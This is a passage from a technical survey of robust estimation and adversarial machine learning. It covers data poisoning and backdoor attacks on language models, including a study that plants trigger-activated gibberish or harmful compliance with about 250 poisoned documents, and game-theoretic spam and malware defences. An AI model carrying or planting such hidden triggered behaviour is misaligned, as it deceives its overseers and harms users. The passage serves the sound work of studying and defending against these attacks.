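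Data can also contain both kinds of corruption at once. In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) let the adversary replace a fraction ε of the observations and move the rest by an average distance of at most r, and they give a computationally efficient estimator for this case. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) notes that most earlier work on Wasserstein perturbations studied only statistical questions and gave no efficient algorithms.

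The effects of the two kinds of corruption add up. With ε = 0.1 alone, no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14. If the adversary may also shift every point by 0.1, he can make two means that are 0.48 apart indistinguishable. He moves the two normal curves 0.1 towards each other and hides the remaining gap of 0.28 with the corrupted tenth of the points. No estimator can then guarantee an error below 0.24.

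### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image or an unusual phrase in a text, with a chosen output. The trained model behaves normally unless the trigger appears.

An extension of the running example shows how a small corrupted fraction can determine an estimate. The analyst now has 100,000 clean measurements, each labelled with the code of the instrument that took it, and she estimates a separate mean for each instrument. The attacker adds 250 readings of 10 under a code that no genuine instrument uses. The median of all the data moves by about 0.003, but her estimate for the new code is 10, whichever robust estimator she uses, because every record with that code is false. If she collects ten times as much clean data, the corrupted fraction falls by a factor of ten, but the estimate is still 10.

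Neural networks don't keep a separate estimate for each phrase, so one might expect a large amount of clean text to dilute the bad examples. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The training data had about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set at random positions and repeated every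 combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the text that a model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

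With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

They found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more of them when they were packed densely into training batches. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to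 100,000 had little effect on the attack, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

These experiments have limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The planted behaviours were simple, and the largest model was far smaller than the biggest commercial ones. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

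### The guarantee that survives a backdoor

Robust statistics limits how far a small corrupted fraction can move an average over the clean distribution. The poisoned-document study is consistent with this, since its models behaved normally without the trigger. The clean distribution contains practically no triggered inputs, so a model can be wrong on all of them with almost no change in its average error.

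For the same reason, methods that look for a shifted average have little to detect. The spectral filter searches for a direction with too much variance. A group that makes up 0.00016% of the data adds only 0.00016 to a variance of 1, even if it lies ten standard deviations from the rest.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a toy model of a backdoor attack. The data form two normal clusters with opposite labels. The attacker takes a fraction ε of one cluster, moves it a distance *a* in the trigger direction and flips its labels. For small ε, accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to ε², because the terms proportional to ε shift the two classes' margins in opposite directions and their effects on accuracy cancel.

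They then compare two kinds of classifier. A linear classifier tilts against the trigger by an amount proportional to εa, and a triggered input lies a distance a along that direction, so the effect of the attack depends on εa². A classifier that can learn a quadratic feature learns to detect the trigger, and the effect then depends on εa⁴. For the same effect with a hundredth as many poisoned examples, an attacker therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only 3.2 times as strong against the one that learns the feature.

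Seddik and Seddik confirm the gap between the two on standard image data sets and consider their theory consistent with the poisoned-document study. But the theory does not predict a constant number of documents. It assumes unlimited data, and the required trigger strength still rises as the corrupted fraction falls, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the attack fixed.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how general quality on clean text declines as the poisoned share grows, and does not consider backdoors. In a smooth model trained to its optimum, a fraction ε of bad data moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to ε². In the running example, the average moves by 10ε and the squared error rises by 100ε², which is 1 at ε = 0.1 and 0.01 at ε = 0.01.

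The language models they trained did not fit this rule. The loss of quality scaled as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the information, can produce such exponents, but they only hypothesize that this explains the language model results.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some evidence on whether poisoning survives fine-tuning, though it studies an attack without a trigger. The attacker plants comments in public discussions to make a model prefer one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured entity from 55% to 74%. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions left about 40% of that increase. Before fine-tuning, the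 effect was roughly the same in larger models, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of it afterwards. Nobody has shown that the same holds for backdoors in much larger models, but if it does, the near-constant count overstates the risk to finished assistants.

### Restrictions that make the truth recoverable

So far, the structure of the attack has hurt the analyst, but it can also help her if it restricts the attacker, as when corruption falls in random places. Huber contamination lets the bad points follow any distribution, whereas mean-shift contamination lets the adversary change only their centres. Under mean-shift contamination, an observation comes from a normal distribution centred at μ with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it comes from the same distribution moved to another centre z, which the adversary chooses freely and may change from point to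 point.

Consistent estimation is possible under this restriction, meaning that the error shrinks to zero as data accumulate. This is because a mean-shift adversary cannot carry out attacks like the one behind the floor of 0.14, which used bad points whose distribution cuts off sharply below 0.14. The normal noise in every point would blur that edge.

The proof uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a distribution is the average of e^(iωx) as a function of the frequency ω. When an observation is a centre plus independent noise, the two functions multiply:

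$$\varphi_{\text{data}}(\omega) = \varphi_{\text{centres}}(\omega)\;\varphi_{\text{noise}}(\omega)$$

The analyst can estimate the left-hand side from the data and divide by φ_noise(ω), which she knows, to estimate the function for the centres. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the centres equal μ, so this function is within 2ε of e^(iωμ) at every frequency. To tell apart two candidate means that differ by δ, she needs a frequency at which their values of e^(iωμ) differ by more than 4ε, so ω must be about 4ε/δ or higher. But for normal noise φ_noise(ω) is e^(−ω²/2), so at high frequencies she divides by a tiny number, which greatly magnifies any sampling error.

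An accurate estimate therefore requires a very large number of observations. Earlier work showed that when ε is a fixed constant below one half, this number must grow exponentially in 1/δ². Earlier methods for vectors also took time exponential in the number of coordinates. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, gave the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of observations and coordinates. It repeatedly finds a smaller set of directions that still contains almost all of the mean, and searches exhaustively only once few directions remain. It works for any ε up to 0.49 and does not need ε as an input.

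*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of samples needed to estimate the mean depends on the shape of the noise. The last column of the table omits constants and logarithmic factors, including the constant in the exponent for normal noise.

| Noise in one dimension | Observations that suffice for error δ | With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 |
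|---|---|---|
| Uniform on an interval | 1/δ | 100 |
| Laplace (a sharp peak and exponential tails) | ε²/δ⁴ | one million |
| Normal | e raised to the power (ε/δ)² | about 10⁴³ |

The smoother the noise, the less fine detail the analyst can recover from the data. If the characteristic function of the noise is zero beyond some frequency, no amount of data will let her reach arbitrary accuracy. With normal noise she can reach it in principle, but with a sample of 100, knowing that the corruption consists of shifts helps her little.

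### Knowing the shift

A stronger assumption about the attack helps more. Suppose an analyst knows that an attacker has added 1.41 to a tenth of her measurements, but not which ones. The attack raises the sample mean from 0 to 0.141, and she can remove the error by subtracting 0.141. No method could do this against arbitrary contamination.

If the attacker actually shifted the points by −1.41, the corrupted average is −0.14. The same correction moves it to −0.28, doubling the error. The table compares this correction with the median, which uses no information about the shift.

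| What happened to the 100 measurements | Plain average | Average minus 0.14 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten shifted by +1.41 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Ten shifted by −1.41 | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.11 |
| No corruption | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Ten replaced by the value 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The analyst can estimate the direction of the shift from the data if she assumes that the attacker moved a tenth of the points by the same amount. Shifting those points upward lengthens the right-hand tail and raises the average cubed deviation from the mean from zero to 0.20. With 100 measurements, the sampling error in this quantity is about 0.31, so she would get the sign wrong roughly a quarter of the time, compared with about 2% of the time with 1,000 measurements. But the attacker could instead add a few extreme values on one side to produce a misleading tail.

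### Backdoors and natural features

The assumptions behind a defence are harder to check when the analyst can't describe the clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, point out that the guarantees of robust statistics depend on knowing something about the clean distribution, such as its tails, and that almost nobody can state such facts about photographs. They argue that without strong assumptions, no method can tell a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

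They support this with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in the training set. Models trained on this set tended to predict "cat" for any picture with an added hat. Each altered picture was fairly plausible and correctly labelled, so a detector that flagged it would also have to flag genuine pictures of cats in hats. In another, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary model predict "tennis ball".

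*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models that nobody had poisoned, including language models. The spectral filter had a similar problem when it deleted a genuine subgroup that looked exactly like an attack. In both cases the same data could have arisen with or without an attack, and only information from outside the data can show which happened.

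Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence makes assumptions, and that an attacker can evade the defence by violating them. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples conflict with the clean data, but correctly labelled poisoned examples needn't.

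Their own proposal assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. To illustrate this, they planted a red square in 1% of a set of small images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection algorithm efficiently approximates the same idea and removes the examples that carry the strongest feature. It worked against a variety of standard attacks. They defend the assumption by noting that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger, and the analyst would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. On clean data, however, the algorithm would presumably remove useful examples of a genuine feature.

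An attacker who controls the whole training process doesn't need to corrupt any data, so a limit on the corrupted fraction does not restrict the attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how such an attacker can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but misclassifies any input after a slight change that only the holder of a secret key can compute.

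### The case for assuming nothing

Arce and colleagues see an advantage in modelling attacks explicitly because researchers understand their mechanisms well. But the attacker chooses the mechanism, and once he learns that the analyst subtracts 0.14, he can just as easily shift the points the other way. Attackers who use the hat trigger or poisoned examples that blend in are likewise adapting to more sophisticated defences. The median's error is at most 0.14 for every choice of ten bad values, so even an attacker who knows the method cannot push it higher.

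Even the median relies on an assumption, because an attacker might corrupt more than a tenth of the data or shift the other ninety points, even slightly. The assumption can still be reasonable if it describes what the attacker is able to do. For example, it could rest on a limit to how many records he can access, which is harder for him to change than his habits.

Mean-shift contamination can be either sort of assumption. If the attacker tampers with the objects before the analyst measures them, her instrument then adds noise that he can't remove, so his points are normal draws around the wrong centres. If he edits the results file, he can write any numbers he likes, and the floor of 0.14 applies again.

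## Modelling the attacker's decision

An analyst who knows what an attacker wants may be able to predict the attacker's actions. A spammer wants people to read his message, so he won't rewrite it so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Most work that uses such knowledge concerns evasion.

### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's owner. The owner gains from each correct label and loses from each mistake, most of all from blocking a legitimate message. In their experiments, the spammer gains 20 for each message that gets through and loses 1 for each word he adds.

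A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists in a simplified version of the game, but the number of possible strategies is so large that computing one is generally hopeless. They therefore study a fixed sequence of moves:

1. The owner trains an ordinary filter on clean messages. They use naive Bayes, which treats the words in a message as independent once the label is known.
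2. The spammer finds the cheapest changes that get each message past this filter, and makes them if they cost less than he gains.
3. The owner works out which original messages the spammer would have turned into the one she received, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x' \mid +) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid +)$$

Here + means spam, A(x) is the spammer's altered version of message x, and x′ is the message that arrives. She then applies Bayes' rule with P_A in place of the clean probability.

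The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adjusted one 164.

The attacker and defender can keep responding to each other. In a simulation of repeated play where the spammer could add words to his messages, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words typical of legitimate mail became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then stopped using them, and they became useful to him again.

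### What the players have to know

Step 2 requires the spammer to know the owner's filter, and step 3 requires the owner to know the spammer's costs and gains exactly. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the other's payoffs and probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely in practice, although they think each side could make a rough guess.

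The assumption that the spammer knows the classifier is easier to defend than the assumption that the owner knows what the spammer wants. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic, but they also give efficient algorithms that let an attacker learn enough about a linear classifier to attack it. The owner has no similar way to learn the spammer's goals.

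Game theory models private information by giving each player a "type" that the other cannot see. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that the standard solution to such games, the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, still requires both sides to share the same probabilities over types, although attackers have good reason to conceal such information.

### Adversarial risk analysis

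Adversarial risk analysis drops the search for an equilibrium and advises only the defender. She treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event, like the weather, and puts probabilities on it. If ψ(d, a) is her expected utility when she chooses d and he chooses a, her best choice is

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \sum_a p(a \mid d)\,\psi(d,a)$$

p(a | d) is difficult to find. The method derives it from a model of the attacker's decision, though the defender could also guess it directly. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a classifier in the following steps.

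First, the defender writes down the attacker's problem. He has a malicious input x and a set of possible alterations a, including leaving x alone. If p_a is his probability that she will block the altered input, he chooses

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \big\{\, p_a\,u_A(\text{blocked}, a) + (1-p_a)\,u_A(\text{passed}, a) \,\big\}$$

where his utility u_A includes the cost of making the alteration.

The defender doesn't know the attacker's utilities u_A or his probabilities p_a, so she gives each a probability distribution. She draws values from these distributions many times and solves the attacker's decision problem for each draw. The share of draws in which he turns x into x′ estimates p(x → x′ | x, +), the probability that a malicious x will arrive as x′.

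Finally, she uses this probability in her own decision. Write X for the original input and X′ for the one that arrives. A classifier that takes the observed x′ as clean chooses the label c that maximises

$$\sum_y u(c,y)\;p(y \mid X = x')$$

while a classifier that allows for an attack maximises

$$\sum_y u(c,y)\;p(y \mid X' = x')$$

If the attacker alters only malicious inputs, the probabilities in the second expression are, up to a common factor,

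$$p(+ \mid X'=x') \propto p(+)\sum_x p(x \to x' \mid x,+)\,p(x \mid +), \qquad p(- \mid X'=x') \propto p(-)\,p(x' \mid -)$$

where − marks a legitimate input. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, notes that the rule of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which every p(x → x′ | x, +) is 0 or 1.

### A filter with two possible messages

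Suppose a filter checks only whether a message contains the word "meeting". Out of 100 unaltered messages, 50 are spam and 50 are legitimate. The word appears in 5 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. A message without the word is spam with probability 45/75, or 0.6, and a message with it is spam with probability 5/25, or 0.2. A defender who counts all mistakes equally blocks messages without the word and labels 65 of the 100 correctly.

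Now a spammer can add the word to the 45 spam messages that lack it. A delivered message is worth 1 to him and a blocked one 0. Adding the word reduces his payoff by b, because it makes the message a little less persuasive. He adds the word if he thinks doing so lowers his chance of being blocked by more than b.

The defender thinks b could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. She guesses that the attacker's estimate of the drop in his chance of being blocked is between 0.3 and 0.5, centred on 0.4, the difference between her own spam probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. If she draws b = 0.12 and a drop of 0.45, he adds the word. If she draws b = 0.44 and a drop of 0.33, he leaves the message alone. Over many draws, he adds the word 80% of the time.

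She therefore expects 36 of the 45 messages to change. Of the messages that arrive with the word "meeting", 41 are spam and 20 are legitimate, so the probability of spam is 0.67. Of those without it, 9 are spam and 30 are legitimate, so the probability is 0.23. She should now block the messages that contain the word and pass the rest, which reverses her clean rule. If her forecast is right, she labels 71 messages correctly, while the clean rule would label 29 correctly.

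The 71 is higher than the 65 she got without an attacker, because the spammer's alterations have made his messages easier to tell apart. But the new rule blocks 20 legitimate messages. If she loses 1 for each spam message she passes and 5 for each legitimate message she blocks, and gains 1 for each correct label, her best choice is to let everything through.

### Experiments on real spam

Naveiro and colleagues used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each contained. The spammer could add at most one word. The base classifier was naive Bayes, and they averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test data.

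| | Accuracy | Share of spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 0.886 | 0.19 |
| Naive Bayes, attacked | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| Attacker-aware classifier, attacked | 0.919 | 0.18 |

The attacker-aware classifier also blocked only 2% of the legitimate messages. (The published tables give 0.680 as the share for naive Bayes, but its accuracy implies a share of about 0.068.) As in the two-message example, the attacker-aware classifier did better under attack than naive Bayes did on clean data. The spammer rarely left a message unaltered, so a legitimate message that resembled unaltered spam no longer looked suspicious.

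They repeated the test on three collections of email, with up to two words added to each message. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.72 to 0.90, from 0.53 to 0.82 and from 0.80 to 0.96. On the second and third collections, naive Bayes had missed every spam message.

The simulated defender, however, knew a lot about the spammer. Her distributions were centred on his true costs and gains, and the one for his gain had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. Naveiro and colleagues therefore also changed the spammer's beliefs about being blocked, without telling the defender, and compared her with a game-theoretic defender who treated the assumed beliefs as certain. When the spammer's beliefs were close to those assumed, the two did about equally well, and a defender who allowed for too much uncertainty did worse. When his beliefs were far from those assumed, the defender who allowed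 for uncertainty did better, and her accuracy stayed above 0.87 throughout. These tests changed only the spammer's beliefs and kept his aims and options as the defender had modelled them.

### Sampling the original input

The method above needs p(x | y), a model of the inputs in each class, and many good classifiers provide only p(y | x). Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extend it to these classifiers and to more than two classes. Their defender draws possible originals x₁, …, x_N from p(x | x′) and averages the clean classifier's probabilities over them:

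$$p(y \mid X'=x') \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N p(y \mid x_n)$$

To draw the originals, they use approximate Bayesian computation, which replaces a formula for a probability with simulation:

1. Draw an input x from a model of clean data.
2. Draw its label from p(y | x).
3. If the label is benign, leave x unchanged. Otherwise draw the attacker's utilities and beliefs, and compute his best alteration.
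4. Keep x if the result matches the input x′ that arrived, and discard it if not.

Exact matches are rare when inputs have many features, so step 4 accepts results within a chosen tolerance of x′, often comparing a smaller set of summary features.

They tested this on software files described by 76 yes-or-no features and classed as trojans, adware, viruses or benign programs. Half the files were malware. A regression classifier had an accuracy of 0.68 on unaltered files and 0.52 when the attacker could change one feature of each malware file. The attacker-aware version, with the 12 most influential features as its summary, reached 0.66.

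A simpler defence assumed that the original was equally likely to be any input that differed from x′ in one feature. Its accuracy was 0.52, no better than with no defence. It used the right limit on the size of the change, so the fuller defence's gain came from modelling why the attacker would choose one change over another. As in the spam study, though, that defence's distributions were centred on the attacker's true values.

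The averaging formula can also fail, because it assumes that once the original is known, the altered input gives no further information about the label. This is false if only malware is altered, since any altered file must then be malware. In the two-message example, 36 of the 61 messages that arrive with "meeting" originally lacked it, so the formula gives a spam probability of (36 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.2)/61, or 0.44, but the true figure is 0.67. For messages without the word, it gives 0.6 instead of 0.23. A defender using the formula would make the same decisions as if there were no attacker, and would label 29 messages correctly.

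She can fix this by keeping the label from step 2 with each accepted x and counting how many labels are malicious. The formula's error is small when the original almost determines the label, but the malware classifier was right only 68% of the time on clean files. This may be one reason the defence beat the clean classifier on spam but not on malware.

### Simulating attacks during training

Sampling originals for every prediction takes too long for images, which have hundreds of features or more. For classifiers that a computer can train by following gradients, such as neural networks, Gallego and colleagues move the work to the training stage. It is easier to simulate how an attacker would alter a known input than to work backwards from an altered one. For each training example x with label y, they simulate an altered version x′ and adjust the network's parameters β to increase

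$$\log p(y \mid x,\beta) + \log p(y \mid x',\beta) - |f_\beta(x) - f_\beta(x')| - |\log p(x \mid \beta) - \log p(x' \mid \beta)|$$

where f_β(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to the classes. The first two terms reward correct labels on both versions and the third penalises any change in the scores. The last term uses the same scores to define a probability density over inputs and penalises any difference in density between the two versions. Computing such a density normally requires an intractable constant, but it cancels in the subtraction.

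Standard adversarial training also trains on altered inputs, but it assumes one fixed method of attack and an attacker who knows the network exactly. Gallego and colleagues randomize the size and number of the attacker's steps and add noise to each step. They also attack several versions of the network with different parameters, because the attacker may not know the real ones.

They tried this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, trained on 50,000 images and tested on 10,000. They report that the added uncertainty made the network substantially more accurate under two standard attacks. The gap in average log-density between clean and attacked images, which the method tries to remove, was 2.20 with no defence, 1.76 with adversarial training and 0.07 with their method.

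At prediction time this network treats its input as clean, so its protection depends on how well the simulated attacks cover the real ones.

### What the attacker thinks the defender will do

To forecast the attack, the defender must estimate how likely the attacker thinks she is to block him. His estimate depends on how he models her decision, including her forecast of his attack, and so on without end. In the two-message example, this regress determines which rule is right. The table shows how many of the 100 messages she labels correctly.

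| | Spammer expects her to block messages without the word, and adds it to 80% of his | Spammer expects her to block messages with the word, and adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She blocks messages without the word | 29 | 65 |
| She blocks messages with the word | 71 | 35 |

If the attacker expects the defender to use her clean rule, she should switch. If he expects her to switch, she should keep the clean rule, and so on. In the only equilibrium, he adds the word a third of the time. Half of the messages with the word are then spam, as are half of those without it, so she can do no better than toss a coin.

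Rios Insua and colleagues accept the regress and recommend that the defender stop at the level where she has no more information, and put a non-informative distribution, one that favours no value, on whatever she cannot assess there. They connect this with level-k thinking, a theory in which people reason only a few steps ahead. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one step and base the attacker's beliefs on the defender's own probabilities, as in the two-message example.

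However, the point at which the defender stops modelling the spammer's beliefs can change her decision. Suppose she has no idea what he believes, and treats his probabilities of being blocked with and without the word as independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With the same distribution for the cost b, he adds the word 29% of the time. This is less than a third, so she goes back to her clean rule.

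She can do better by tracking the share of messages that contain "meeting". This share is a quarter when the spammer alters nothing, and it rises to 61% if he alters 80% of the spam that lacks the word. She should switch rules when it passes 40%, as long as half of all messages are still spam. She can then respond to his behaviour without modelling his reasoning, but he can change that behaviour while she is still counting.

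Rios Insua and colleagues describe a more general form of learning, in which the defender starts with several models of her opponent and raises the probability of those that predict his moves. They illustrate the value of watching an opponent with repeated games of chicken. Two programs that ignored each other's behaviour settled on a poor outcome, while a program that predicted its opponent's moves from their past frequencies reached its preferred equilibrium.

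### The attacker's utilities and the computing cost

A defender may doubt that she can assign numbers to the aims of an attacker she doesn't know. Gallego and colleagues suggest scaling the attacker's utilities between 0 and 1 and choosing a distribution for each. If she knows only which outcomes he prefers, she can discard any draws from these distributions that contradict his ranking. Naveiro and colleagues ask her for a best guess and a spread.

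Rough numbers are often enough. In the two-message example, any forecast above one third leads to the same decision as 80%. If she had assumed the cost b was uniform from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 0.5, the forecast would have been 40% and her choice would have been the same. She would return to the clean rule only if the upper limit were above 1.2.

Classification takes a lot of computation because the defender has to consider every original that could have become x′ and simulate the attacker's decision for each. With 54 words there are 2⁵⁴ possible manipulations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. If the spammer can only add one word, there are at most 55 originals. When Naveiro and colleagues sampled half of the originals, accuracy fell only from 0.919 to 0.905 and the typical classification took half as long. With a tenth of them, accuracy fell to 0.841. Spreading the work over 16 processor cores made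 it nearly five times faster.

### Coarsening and poisoned data

Rios Insua and colleagues suggest that the coarsened posteriors of Miller and Dunson could help defend against an adversary. Gallego and colleagues claim that robust models of that kind perform badly against adversaries because they don't model the adversary, but their experiments don't test a coarsened posterior.

All these experiments also assume clean training data. Rios Insua and colleagues formulate the defender's problem to cover poisoning too, by averaging over the possible original data sets, but they work out only the evasion case.

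In the example of the hundred measurements, the attacker shifts ten of them by 1.41 and so moves their mean by 0.14. The analyst thinks he is 80% likely to want a high estimate and 20% likely to want a low one. To minimise her expected squared error, she should subtract the expected shift, 0.085, from the mean. Ignoring sampling error, her root-mean-square error is then 0.11, compared with 0.13 if she subtracts the full 0.14 and 0.14 if she subtracts nothing.

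The median does as well, with an error of 0.11 whichever direction the attacker chooses, and it requires no assumptions about the attacker's aims. Modelling those aims helps the analyst only if she is more than about 80% sure of the direction and her confidence is justified. If she is justifiably 95% sure, her typical error falls to 0.06.
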